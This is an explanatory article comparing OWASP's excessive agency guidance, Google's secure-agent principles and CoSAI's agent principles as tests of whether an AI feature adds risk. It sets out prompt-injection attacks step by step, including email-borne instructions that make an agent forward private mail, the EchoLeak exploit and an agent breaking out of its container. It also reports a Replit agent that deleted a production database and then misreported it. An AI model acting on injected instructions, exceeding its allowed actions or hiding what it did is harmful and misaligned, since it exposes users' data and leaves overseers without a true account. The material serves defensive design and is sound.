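# OWASP's excessive agency, Google's SAIF and CoSAI's principles as tests of whether an AI feature adds risk

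## Who publishes the guidance, and what a test of feature risk has to do

Agent security is the branch of computer security that deals with AI systems that take actions as well as answer questions. Much of the risk in such a system depends on what its developer has connected to the language model. For example, a developer might add a feature that lets a chat assistant, which previously only answered questions, read the user's email and send messages from the user's address. The underlying language model stays the same.

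This feature makes the assistant an agent, a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, often over many steps. It acts through tools, which are functions the model can call to read data or do something in another system. Here one tool fetches messages and another sends them. Each tool has permissions, the access that the mail service grants it. Fetching messages takes read access, perhaps to a single folder. If the developer requests full control of the mailbox because that is quicker to set up, the same tool may also be able to delete mail, even if nobody wanted it to. This violates least privilege, an old security rule that a component should get only the access its task needs.

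The worst trouble arises because anyone can send the user an email. Díaz, Kern and Olive (2025) explain in *Google’s Approach for Secure AI Agents* that current language models do not rigorously separate the parts of their input. The developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's message all reach the model as one prompt. An attacker can therefore try prompt injection, which means writing text to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text is in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

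Suppose an attacker sends the user an ordinary-looking newsletter with a line at the bottom telling the assistant to forward the latest password-reset message to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the fetching tool passes the newsletter to the model along with the other new messages. If the model treats that line as an instruction, it calls the sending tool, and the mail service accepts the request because it carries the user's authority.

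The sending tool here is an outbound channel, a route by which data can reach an outsider. Removing it might leave other routes open. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes how an agent can share a document with the attacker, open a website with the stolen data in the address, or leak data through an image link. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Díaz and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to email Mike about a project, and the agent picks the wrong Mike. They say the possible harm grows with the actions available to the agent, so someone who judged the assistant by its model alone would miss the change.

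### The three bodies

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is an online community, backed by a US non-profit foundation, that publishes free guidance on software security. In 2023 its contributors launched a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on large language models. In March 2025 OWASP (2025) folded the list into a broader GenAI Security Project, which by its own count had over 600 contributing experts from more than 18 countries. The project's charter opens participation to researchers, engineers, policymakers and companies that use generative AI. Sponsors pay for operations and outreach. OWASP's *Sponsors and Supporters* page lists Straiker and HiddenLayer, which sell protection for AI systems, so some of the money comes from firms that stand to gain if the risks sound serious. OWASP (2026) wrote the newest Top 10 for developers, architects, security teams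 and chief information security officers. The entry that matters most for the email feature is excessive agency, which means that a system has more functionality, permissions or autonomy than it needs.

The Secure AI Framework (SAIF) comes from one company, Google, which released it on 8 June 2023, when SiliconANGLE reported it in *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). Google's launch post called it "a conceptual framework for secure AI systems". The company's *Why SAIF?* page says SAIF grew out of the internal framework Google uses for its own AI, and offers it to "any organization involved in creating AI models, products, or features". Outsiders can use SAIF, but it has no members. In May 2025, Díaz and colleagues extended the approach to agents, with three principles for "agentic product developers": human controllers, limited powers and observable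 actions. Simon Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, quotes their description of the result as "our aspirational framework for secure AI agents".

Google also helped create the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI). In *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations*, Google security executives Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote that they had worked for a year to pull it together. It began on 18 July 2024 as a project of OASIS Open, an international consortium for standards and open-source software. OASIS Open (2024) named Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal as premier sponsors, with Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI among the other founders. According to OASIS Open's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* (2026), Meta joined in February 2026, when the coalition had more than 40 partner organisations.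 Anyone may contribute technical work, overseen by a governing board and a technical steering committee.

CoSAI (2025) wrote its principles for agents, which are similar to Google's three, for "agent developers, adopters, and security engineers". CoSAI's charter (2024) excludes misinformation, hallucination, bias and other questions of content safety. A test based on CoSAI's work can therefore cover a hijacked mailbox but not an assistant that writes false or hateful emails. OWASP has a broader scope, and its 2026 ranking of ten risks includes misinformation, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

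These bodies are connected. The CoSAI charter kept SAIF apart from the coalition's work but left Google free to contribute it, and Google did so in September 2025, as OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) records. In July 2026 CoSAI (2026) welcomed OWASP to its technical steering committee. The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) also lists CoSAI and OWASP as charter members of a new coordinating group. So when OWASP, Google and CoSAI all advise limiting what an agent can do, their agreement is closer to one professional consensus than to three independent findings.

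Following any of this guidance is voluntary. None of the three publishers has legal power over a launch, and a developer can ship the email feature without reading any of their documents. Sponsorship does not change that. The purpose members set out in CoSAI's charter is to develop and share methods, and it does not include a promise to apply them.

The guidance also keeps moving. OWASP (2024) traces excessive agency to version 1.1 of its first list and says that it updated the entry for 2025; OWASP later added a separate Top 10 for agents. CoSAI replaced its advice on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting models to tools, within eight months. Anyone who cites "the OWASP criterion" or "the CoSAI principles" should therefore give a date. These are the main documents:

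| Date | Publisher | Document |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Google | Secure AI Framework (SAIF) |
| 2023 | OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2023–24 list (version 1.1) |
| By December 2024 | OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2025 edition |
| By March 2025 | OWASP | Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations |
| May 2025 | Díaz and colleagues, for Google | Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents |
| July 2025 | CoSAI | Principles for Secure-by-Design Agentic Systems |
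| September 2025 | OASIS Open, for CoSAI | CoSAI Risk Map, from Google's SAIF data |
| December 2025 | OWASP | Top 10 for Agentic Applications |
| January 2026 | CoSAI | Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security |
| April 2026 | CoSAI | Agentic Identity and Access Management |
| August 2026 | OWASP | Top 10 for LLM Applications, 2026 edition |
| September 2026 | OWASP | Agent Control Standard |
| September 2026 | CoSAI | Zero Trust for AI Systems; MCP Security, version 2.0 |

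Google also keeps undated SAIF web pages, including a map of agent risks and a self-assessment questionnaire.

### From advice to a verdict

OWASP, Google and CoSAI write for people who build or defend systems. A builder who opens SAIF already knows what the assistant is for, which permissions it holds and how its tests went, and wants to know what to do next. Journalists, regulators and customers deciding whether to switch on the email feature start from a help page and perhaps a blog post, and they want to know whether the product is riskier than it was. Shostack, in *Google's approach to AI Agents*, treats Google's paper as a kind of template for a threat model, a generic outline of what can go wrong. Someone still has to fill in the template for a particular product.

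What the customer needs is a feature-risk criterion: a rule that takes a description of a feature and returns a verdict on whether it changes the risk of the product. The three bodies do not offer their guidance as such a rule. It can still serve as raw material for one, but using it to judge a launch is a further step, and that step demands four things:

1. a baseline, the situation with which the judge compares the new feature;
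2. a threshold, the amount or kind of difference that counts;
3. facts that an outsider can check;
4. a rule for when a later change to the feature calls for a new judgement.

Whether the email feature adds risk can depend on the baseline. It clearly adds risk compared with last week's product, because injected text can now reach a mailbox, but it may add none compared with what the task requires. Least privilege limits access to what the task needs, so an assistant that reads one folder and drafts replies for the user to send could pass. CoSAI's call for "strict, purpose-specific entitlements" similarly ties access to purpose. The baseline also depends on what the user did before, since someone who used to paste whole email threads into the chat window was already giving the model text from strangers.

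These comparisons answer different questions and are easy to confuse. Díaz and colleagues write that an agent's autonomy and power, which make it useful, "correlate directly with increased risk". A feature can therefore have exactly the powers its task needs and still make the product more dangerous than it was. Guidance based on need can be used to identify unnecessary risk, but judging whether a feature adds risk also requires a comparison with the earlier product.

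A test of feature risk needs a threshold because nearly every new tool adds some risk, and a rule that flags both a weather lookup and a mailbox isn't useful. CoSAI tells practitioners to set "risk-based thresholds that trigger human review", and contrasts a system that summarises news articles with one that executes financial transactions or modifies production infrastructure. The email assistant falls in between. It moves no money, but a mailbox receives password-reset messages, so someone who controls the mail can take over other accounts. CoSAI leaves the exact threshold to the organisation, which is sensible for a builder who knows how much risk the organisation will accept. However, two outside judges could both follow this guidance and reach opposite verdicts on the same launch. A criterion has to fix its threshold beforehand, as Willison's three-part test does by setting it at the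 combination of private data, untrusted content and an outbound channel in one system.

Outsiders have the most trouble getting facts they can check. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* asks builders, among other things, whether the agent has its own identity with narrowly scoped credentials and whether they have tested it against prompt injection. Google does not collect or share the answers, and offers the questionnaire "for informational purposes only". This probably encourages honesty, since a bad answer doesn't hurt the builder. It also means that customers see the answers only if the builder publishes them.

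By trying the product, a user can see whether the assistant asks before it sends a message, and usually what access it requests when it connects to the mailbox. Trying it doesn't show how the developer stores credentials or who reviews the logs. Resistance to attack is even harder to establish from outside because, as Díaz and colleagues note, a model may behave differently when it gets the same input again, so an injection that has failed ten times may still succeed. An outsider can therefore apply a criterion much more easily if it depends on how the developer has put the feature together (which tools it has, whose data it reads, where its output can go) than if it depends on how well the model resists manipulation.

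The last demand arises because the email feature will change after launch. The developer may give the assistant a memory, let it answer mail overnight, connect it to other companies' tools or drop the confirmation before sending. Díaz and colleagues see a risk in each of these. Injected text in an agent's memory can influence later, unrelated sessions, and an agent that works asynchronously may act while no user is overseeing it. A third-party tool can come with a deceptive description. They also want explicit human confirmation before critical or irreversible actions. Any of these changes could matter more than the original launch and still get only a line in the release notes.

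CoSAI comes closest to a rule here. It asks for continuous checks that "the system running in production is precisely the system that was approved". These checks can detect differences, but someone still has to decide which ones matter. Read strictly, the advice would require a new review for every corrected typo. A workable rule would list the changes that trigger a review: a new tool, a wider permission, a new source of text that strangers can write, a new outbound channel, the loss of an approval step, or a change of model. A new model may resist injection better or worse than the old one, even if the feature's description stays the same.

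## OWASP's excessive agency: functionality, permissions and autonomy

Of this guidance, OWASP's work on excessive agency comes closest to a rule that a customer could apply to the email feature, because it mostly concerns what the developer has connected to the model. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines the term as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when a language model's output is "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated".

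OWASP locates excessive agency in what a system can do with a model's output, regardless of why that output is bad. A weak model may have invented something, or a developer may have written a harmless prompt badly. The output may also result from malicious instructions that an attacker typed into the chat or hid in an email, or that came from a compromised tool the agent called earlier or a compromised agent working on the same task. If two assistants use the same model and receive the same malicious email, one that can only display text cannot damage a mailbox. OWASP treats careless handling of the output, such as showing it in a browser without cleaning it first, as a separate weakness.

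### The three root causes

OWASP traces excessive agency to "one or more of" three root causes: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

Functionality is excessive when an agent's tools can do more than the system needs. In OWASP's example, a developer wants an agent to read documents from a repository and picks a third-party extension (OWASP's word for a tool) that can also modify and delete them. A developer may also try out one extension, switch to a better one and forget to remove the first, which the agent can still call. A function can also be too general. If a developer lets an agent save its output by running shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, the agent can run any other command too. OWASP recommends a tool that only writes files.

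Permissions are excessive when other systems give the tool more access than it needs. OWASP describes an extension that only has to read from a database but logs in under an identity that can also update, insert and delete records. Another extension fetches the current user's documents through a privileged account that can open everybody's files. OWASP recommends that developers limit access in the database itself. An agent that recommends products might get read access to the products table and nothing else. A tool working for a particular user should also act with that user's own rights, and as few of them as possible.

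Functionality and permissions are easy to confuse. Functionality is what the tool offers the model, and permissions are what the database or mail service allows the tool to do. For example, a delete function fails if the tool's account can only read.

Autonomy is excessive when an application or tool "fails to independently verify and approve high-impact actions". OWASP's example is an extension that deletes a user's documents without asking for confirmation. The approval has to come from outside the model, because a model that an attacker has fooled would probably approve the attacker's request. OWASP tells developers to make the receiving system check every request against its security policy instead of letting the model decide what it may do.

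A feature can fail on one of these dimensions and pass on the other two, as some variations on OWASP's examples show:

| Design | Functionality | Permissions | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader with an unneeded delete function; its account can only read the user's own files | Excessive | Passes | Passes |
| Document reader with read functions only; its account can open every user's files | Passes | Excessive | Passes |
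| Clean-up assistant that deletes the user's old documents, as intended, without asking first | Passes | Passes | Excessive |

The reading tool with the unneeded delete function can't delete anything today, because the repository refuses the request. It still has excessive functionality in OWASP's sense. That classification makes sense for a builder, since somebody may later widen the account's rights for an unrelated reason, and the delete function will then work. A customer judging the launch learns less from it, because an action does damage only if the tool can perform it, the other system permits it and no approval step stops it. A single excess therefore doesn't prove that the product can cause harm now.

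In other cases one excess is enough. The document reader whose account can open every user's files has only the read functions it needs, and nobody would expect it to ask before each read, but the account's excessive permissions can still expose a colleague's documents.

### Who states the purpose

OWASP measures functionality and permissions against the "intended operation" of the system or application. This gives the criterion a baseline, the first thing a test of feature risk needs. But OWASP doesn't say who decides the intended operation, and in practice the developer usually does.

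A company could make the email feature pass OWASP's test by rewriting its help page. A sending tool is excessive if the company launches the feature as an assistant that summarises your mail, but it is part of the intended operation if the company launches the same code as an assistant that manages your mail.

An outside judge can limit this freedom by assessing each task separately. Summarising mail doesn't require sending it, even in a product that manages mail. OWASP similarly advises that an extension that reads mail to summarise it should have no functions for deleting or sending. A developer could follow this advice in a broader product by giving the model the sending tool only when the user asks to send something. That takes more engineering than one fixed set of tools, and OWASP's definition doesn't clearly require it.

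Unlike its descriptions of excessive functionality and permissions, OWASP's description of excessive autonomy doesn't mention need. The clean-up assistant in the table therefore fails even though its developer intended it to delete files unattended. A broad statement of purpose can justify a tool or a permission, but not a high-impact action that nobody approved. It is still hard to decide what counts as "high-impact", because OWASP gives only examples, such as deleting documents and posting on social media for a user, and leaves the threshold to the developer.

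### The mailbox attack, step by step

OWASP brings the three root causes together in a scenario that closely resembles the email feature. A personal assistant app has access to someone's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages. It only needs to read them, but the developer has chosen a plugin that can also send mail. The attack then goes as follows:

1. The attacker sends the user an email that contains instructions for the model.
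2. The assistant reads the email in order to summarise it, and the model follows the instructions.
3. The agent searches the inbox for sensitive information.
4. The agent calls the sending function and forwards what it found to the attacker.

OWASP gives three ways to avoid this, one for each excess. The developer can use an extension that only reads mail, so the model has no sending function to call. The developer can connect to the mail service through OAuth, a standard way of giving an app limited access to an account, and request read-only access. The mail service will then reject any attempt to send. Or the app can leave every message as a draft until the user has reviewed it and pressed "send".

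Any one of these repairs stops the attack at the fourth step, but the first three steps still happen. The model is no harder to trick, and the agent can still search the inbox because searching needs only the read access that the task requires. The attacker could still distort the summary, for example by getting the model to leave out a warning from the user's bank. The repairs also close only one outbound channel, so any other in the app would make the theft possible again.

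The available fixes depend on what the app is for. If it only summarises mail, the developer can give it a read-only tool and read-only access without the user losing any features. The email feature in the previous section is supposed to send messages, so either fix would remove part of it. That leaves its developer with only the approval step, which works only if the user notices the strange address.

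OWASP also suggests limiting how many messages the app can send, but it classes rate limits, like logging, as ways to reduce damage rather than as prevention. The limit would do little here, since one forwarded password-reset message may be all the attacker wants.

Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that, in the same example, an attacker who fools the model may be able to send mail as any user if the summarising tool runs under its own identity instead of the user's. Read-only access would not fully solve this, because a shared identity might also let the tool read other people's mail. A developer therefore has to limit both the kind of access and whose data it covers.

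Running a tool with the user's own permissions has limits too. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, describes EchoLeak, a real exploit in which Microsoft's Copilot leaked data using the victim's permissions. In Sotiropoulos's account, an attacker plants instructions in an email thread. When the user later asks Copilot for a summary, it compiles earlier messages and attachments and sends them out. Using the victim's permissions didn't prevent the leak because the victim was entitled to read all of that material. Sotiropoulos recommends least privilege adapted to agents, together with content checks, usage monitoring and separation of duties.

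### From LLM08 to LLM03

In the 2023 version of the entry, *LLM08*, the malicious email in the mailbox scenario makes the assistant send spam from the user's address. In the 2025 edition, the email makes the assistant search the inbox and steal the contents. Spam requires only a sending tool, whereas the theft also requires access to private data, so the newer scenario contains all three parts of Willison's test. OWASP kept the advice about rate limits, which made more sense against spam.

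Three other changes between the editions affect anyone who uses the entry as a test:

- The 2023 definition referred to "unexpected/ambiguous" outputs, and OWASP added "manipulated" for 2025. This made the definition clearer without extending it much, since the earlier text already listed prompt injection among the causes.
- OWASP added compromised peer agents to the triggers.
- The 2023 advice was to have a person approve "all actions" before the system takes them. The 2025 advice limits this to "high-impact actions".

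The change to the approval advice matters most. Under the 2023 advice, an assistant would have needed permission even to fetch a message, which few users would tolerate. The 2025 wording is more practical, but two judges can now disagree about which actions need approval.

In the 2025 edition, the entry moved from eighth place to sixth, as LLM06. It became LLM03 in the edition that OWASP published in early August 2026. The definition seems unchanged, since the one in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* matches the 2025 wording and has the same three causes. Citadelo also found little change in the measures OWASP recommends. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, calls the whole edition "more evolution than revolution". The visible change to the entry is its new references to OWASP's separate list for agents,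 reported in Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026).

A feature that had excessive agency under the 2025 text should therefore also have it under the 2026 text. The rise to third place changes how much attention the weakness gets, but not the test for finding it.

### How OWASP made the 2026 ranking

Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgement. ReversingLabs reports that for 2026 the project also gathered records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms. It then built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, which identified 6,639 records with enough detail to sort. The project excluded the other 1,075, about 14%.

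The project gave the practitioners' vote about 75% of the weight and the incidents about 25%. Its leaders said the list is a consensus product and that one noisy year of data shouldn't override practitioners' judgement. The incidents can still move an entry by a tier when the incident data and the vote differ widely. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs that this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision.

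Citadelo sets the new order beside the old one:

| Risk | 2025 place | 2026 place | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 1 | none |
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | none |
| Excessive Agency | 6 | 3 | up 3 |
| Supply Chain | 3 | 4 | down 1 |
| Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | 5 | down 1 |
| Unbounded Consumption | 10 | 6 | up 4 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | up 2 |
| Hidden Context Exposure (formerly System Prompt Leakage) | 7 | 8 | down 1 |
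| Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | 9 | down 1 |
| Improper Output Handling | 5 | 10 | down 5 |

Invicti wrongly calls excessive agency's rise the biggest on the list. Its own summary shows that Unbounded Consumption, which covers attacks and faults that run up huge computing costs, rose further, from tenth place to sixth.

Commentators also disagree about why Unbounded Consumption rose. Superblocks' *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes the rise to incident data, while Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* attributes it to practitioners' votes. Invicti's account fits Mend.io's better, because it names only two entries on which votes and incidents diverged sharply, and Unbounded Consumption isn't one of them. Those entries are prompt injection, which voters ranked first but which would have fallen out of the top ten on incident data alone, and misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in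 the votes and near the top in the incident data.

Sources also disagree about whether excessive agency is the best-supported entry. OWASP's (2026) announcement of the edition includes a statement from Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, that expert judgement and the record agree most clearly on excessive agency. Bargury is a supporter of the project and sits on the expert review board for its work on agents. Infosecurity Magazine and Citadelo, both summarising OWASP's report, instead single out Sensitive Information Disclosure, and Citadelo says that OWASP has the highest confidence in that entry. Invicti makes both claims in the same article. The accounts agree that votes and incidents both supported a high place for excessive agency, but the evidence doesn't justify calling it the best-supported entry.

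The published weights don't fully explain the order. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of positions, prompt injection would have scored at best 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, since it came first in the vote and no higher than eleventh in the incidents. A risk that came second in both would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP presumably combined finer scores than these, or used judgement to settle the top of the list.

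OWASP's explanation for the low incident count, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". This is plausible but hard to test, because a high count would show that the risk is serious, while a low count supposedly shows that people take it seriously. The way incidents are sorted could also affect the count. In the mailbox attack, prompt injection is the trigger, excessive agency is the weakness that lets the agent act, and disclosure of private data is the result. Such a case fits all three categories, so filing it under one leaves it out of the other two counts.

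Third place is also weak evidence about the risk of any single feature. Jeremy London of Keeper Security told ReversingLabs that the rise reflects how organisations now deploy AI, with agents that have memory, tools and permissions replacing simple chat interfaces. More agents will produce more incidents even if each is as safe as before. To find out whether a typical agent had become more dangerous, OWASP would need to know how many agents were running, which vulnerability databases don't record.

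Wilson gave ReversingLabs a stronger reason for the new emphasis. When the list began, he said, prompt injection looked comparable to SQL injection, an old attack on databases that careful programming can largely prevent, but the comparison turned out to be wrong. The project's leaders now advise developers to assume that someone will fool the model, and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when that happens. If they are right, limiting what a fooled agent can reach matters more than making the agent slightly harder to fool.

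### The separate list for agents

OWASP launched its Top 10 for Agentic Applications on 9 December 2025. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) pointed out in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* that the project had already covered excessive agency, but that generative AI had moved in a single year from chatbots to agents that plan, act and coordinate. More than 100 people contributed, with reviewers from NIST (the US standards institute), Cisco, Microsoft and AWS, according to CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI*.

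In the 2026 edition of its list for LLM applications, OWASP distinguished that list from its newer one for agents. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers the model as a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers the model as an actor, with tools it can call, memory it carries between sessions and consequences in other systems. Mend.io takes this to mean that a developer should move to the agentic list as soon as the model becomes an actor, but Invicti and Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* say that such a developer needs both lists. Their reading better explains why excessive agency appears on the LLM list, even though a model without tools can hardly have it.

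In Sotiropoulos's slides, which reproduce a release candidate of the agentic list, five of the ten entries cover parts of excessive agency, and no single entry replaces it.

Tool Misuse and Exploitation (ASI02) is closest to excessive functionality, but it also covers tools that the agent needs. In Sotiropoulos's example, a tool accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's input makes the agent treat valid records as old, so it deletes them and then uses its permitted email tool to send the affected data outside. Every step stays within policy, and the harm comes from the order in which the agent uses its functions. A check for unneeded functions could pass this system, because the agent needs deletion to clean up and email to report.

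Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) extends the idea of excessive permissions to credentials that move between agents. For example, a coding assistant might hold a powerful GitHub token that leaks during a handover to a coordinating agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker could then get the coordinating agent to make a private repository public. Each agent may have had suitable permissions at launch, so anyone who checked only the launch configuration would miss the problem.

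Unexpected Code Execution (ASI05) continues OWASP's older warning about open-ended tools such as a shell. The slides describe how Auto-GPT, an early agent program, visited a web page containing instructions to download and run a script. Auto-GPT ran the attacker's commands inside a container, an isolated software environment, but the commands exploited configuration mistakes to break out into the host computer.

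Human-Agent Trust Exploitation (ASI09) concerns human approval, and therefore autonomy. For example, an attacker corrupts a Copilot's memory, and the Copilot then tells a finance worker that it has verified the policy requirements, so a supplier payment is safe. The worker approves the fraudulent payment. This system would pass a simple check for excessive autonomy because it has an approval step.

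The Rogue Agents category (ASI10) includes failures with no attacker, which OWASP's definition of excessive agency has covered since 2023. Sotiropoulos cites an agent on Replit, a software-building platform, that invented a maintenance task and ran a command that deleted a production database. It then gave misleading answers and didn't report the deletion. Requiring confirmation for destructive commands could have prevented the deletion.

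In these examples, the agentic list is mainly useful when a check for excess would find nothing, because the tools are necessary, the permissions were right at launch or a person approved the action. It is also harder for outsiders to apply. A customer may be able to see that an assistant requests full mailbox access, but usually can't see where its tokens go during a handover.

OWASP calls its general remedy least agency. Cyber Security News summarises the advice as limiting the capabilities of AI agents and requiring human approval for sensitive, irreversible actions. The term adapts least privilege, which concerns access. An assistant with minimal access can still have too much agency if it uses that access at the wrong moment. For example, two assistants might both have the right to send mail from one address, but only one might wait for the user's approval before sending.

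Applying least agency strictly also means asking whether a task needs an agent at all. To summarise the morning's mail, an ordinary program could fetch the new messages, pass them to a model that has no tools, and display the result. Someone could still plant instructions in a message and spoil the summary, but the model could not search the rest of the inbox or send anything.

### The objection that repair needs agency

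Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disputes the high ranking of excessive agency. He argued to ReversingLabs that a system can repair itself only if the AI has enough agency to make the repairs, with people giving high-level direction. If developers cut back that agency for safety, the system becomes less able to find and close its own security gaps, and may end up both less capable and less secure. "The cure for excessive agency is more agency", he said, as long as someone points it at the right thing.

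Maccherone also doubts that approval steps and policy checks can make an agent secure. Reviewers can scan traditional software and sign it off because it stays the same, but an agent produces its behaviour afresh each time it runs, so there is nothing fixed to approve beforehand. He would focus instead on feedback, which means detecting failures quickly, finding their exact cause and letting the system adapt to prevent them from recurring.

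Dave Hayes of FusionAuth, an identity and login company, answers part of this in the same article. He accepts that nobody can guarantee a model won't be fooled. Permissions determine what the model may do after that, and they can be fixed and predictable even though the model isn't. Hayes wants each credential to reach only what the agent strictly needs, to expire quickly and to be easy to revoke. These limits hold whatever the agent tries, so the developer doesn't have to predict its behaviour. Pete Pickerill of Liquibase, a database tools company, adds that for agents working on live systems, the checking has to happen outside the model.

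OWASP's definition also leaves more room for repair agents than Maccherone suggests. An agent that fixes faulty code needs to edit that code, so write access to it isn't excessive. But it rarely needs access to customer records or the right to change its own permissions. The Replit case shows the danger of going without such limits, since the agent deleted the database during maintenance it had made up.

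Maccherone's argument is stronger where nobody can say in advance what a repair will require. A developer might then describe the agent's purpose as keeping the whole system healthy, and almost any permission would count as necessary. The developer could instead start the agent with narrow rights and let it request temporary additional rights for a particular repair. This would slow some repairs, and a fault that spreads in seconds might do damage before a person answers the request.

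## Google's and CoSAI's principles: human controllers, limited powers, observable actions

A repair agent that starts with narrow rights and requests more for a particular job is close to what Google recommends for agents in general. In a May 2025 paper, Díaz and colleagues recommend that an agent's permissions change with the task the user has just set. This is part of their principle that an agent's powers must be limited, which they propose alongside principles on human controllers and observable actions. Google's principles describe properties that every agent should have, whereas OWASP describes a weakness to look for in a system.

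### Rogue actions and data disclosure

Díaz and colleagues derive the principles from two risks. One is rogue actions, an agent's unintended, harmful or policy-violating actions. An attacker may cause them through prompt injection, or the agent may misunderstand its user and, for example, email the wrong Mike. The agent may also misread its surroundings. On a complicated website, it can mistake what a button or form does and buy something by accident.

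The other risk is sensitive data disclosure. Attackers typically steer the agent into retrieving private data and then taking an action that reveals it. Díaz and colleagues mention leaks through web addresses, image links and secrets hidden in commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes. Willison calls disclosure the most common prompt injection risk he has seen demonstrated.

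The newsletter attack on the email feature involves both risks, since the agent sends a message the user didn't want and the message contains private data. Each risk can also occur alone. An assistant that only displays summaries has almost no power to act, but it can still leak data if the app loads an image from an address the attacker wrote. One that files and deletes mail can destroy the user's records even if it has no way to send anything out. A feature that needs all its tools, and so has no excess in OWASP's sense, can still carry both risks.

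### Human controllers

Google's first requirement is that every agent have a well-defined set of people who control it. The system must reliably distinguish their instructions from all other input, especially untrusted data. As part of this requirement, Díaz and colleagues want confirmation before critical or irreversible actions, such as deleting large amounts of data, authorising significant financial transactions or changing security settings.

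In the email feature, the user is a controller, but the sender of the newsletter isn't. The app can track this by recording whether text came from the chat box or the mailbox. But current language models don't rigorously separate the parts of a prompt, so labeling text as a stranger's makes an injection less likely to work without ruling it out. A developer can also use the label outside the model, for example by blocking certain tools once the agent has read a stranger's text. No developer can currently promise that the model will always follow only the controllers' instructions, so this part of the principle is a goal.

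Díaz and colleagues also want agents that serve a team to have their own identities and clear rules about who may access what. Otherwise one person's request could bring up a colleague's private files or trigger an action that affects somebody else. They want users to understand how a shared configuration would change an agent's behaviour, too. Someone could, for instance, share a helpful-looking set of mail instructions that also tells the agent to copy every invoice to an outside address.

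### Permissions that follow the task

Google's principle of limited powers is similar to OWASP's first two dimensions in requiring an agent's actions and access to fit its intended purpose. For example, a research agent shouldn't be able to modify financial accounts. Díaz and colleagues add that the limits must fit the risk tolerance of the user who controls the agent.

Díaz and colleagues then go beyond ordinary least privilege. A payroll program does the same work every month, so its developer can find the smallest set of permissions it needs and leave them in place. This works badly for a general-purpose assistant, because the smallest fixed set has to cover everything a user might ask for. They therefore want general-purpose agents to limit their own permissions at run time to those relevant to the current request. If the user wants help with creative writing, for example, the system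 should disallow file deletion.

Applied to a mail assistant that can read, send and delete, this might look as follows:

| User's request | Reading | Sending | Deleting |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarise this morning's mail" | On | Off | Off |
| "Tell Anna that Tuesday suits me" | Off | On, to Anna only | Off |
| "Read my mail and answer anything urgent" | On | On | Off |

Suppose the malicious newsletter arrives before the user asks for a summary. The model may still follow the newsletter's instruction to forward the password-reset message, but the request fails because the sending permission is off. With fixed permissions, the request would succeed, because the assistant needs to send mail for other tasks.

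The request to answer anything urgent is harder, because it requires reading and sending at the same time. The developer could allow replies only to people who have written to the user, but that includes the attacker. Run-time limits can still reduce the damage, for example by hiding password-reset messages from the agent. Beyond that, the developer has to rely on the user's approval or the model's resistance to injection.

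The system also has to determine what the current task is, and Díaz and colleagues don't say how. If the model chooses its permissions after it has read the mail, the newsletter can influence the choice. Setting them from the user's request before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote would be safer. A model might still misinterpret the request, but an attacker couldn't have influenced the choice. This is harder for longer tasks, since an agent may discover halfway through that it needs a tool nobody expected. The difficulty extends beyond Google's design. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) examines where applying traditional security principles to agents raises new research problems, and presents 11 case studies of real attacks.

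The rest of the principle is easier to put into practice. Developers must be able to set and enforce a maximum level of permission, and the agent must not be able to raise its own privileges beyond what people authorised beforehand. Users must be able to see what authority they have given an agent and revoke it. The maximum is useful because it still applies if the system misjudges the current task.

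### Observable actions

Under the third principle, observability, Díaz and colleagues want developers to log the inputs an agent receives, the tools it calls, the parameters it passes and the outputs it produces. Ideally they would also log the intermediate reasoning steps, but Díaz and colleagues require observable planning only "where feasible". The logging also has to protect sensitive data. A full log for the email assistant would contain much of the user's mail and give attackers something else to steal.

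They also want developers to describe each action in a standard way, such as read-only or state-changing, and to mark whether it handles sensitive data. Automatic controls depend on this information. For example, a system can't block state-changing actions after the agent has read a stranger's text unless those actions are labeled.

Finally, the interface should show users which data sources the agent consulted and what it intends to do, especially when the operation is complex or risky. In the newsletter attack, this display could reveal that the agent was about to send a message when the user had only asked for a summary. The user would have to see this before the message was sent, because reading a log afterward could explain the theft but not undo it.

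### Why Google combines fixed rules and model-based defences

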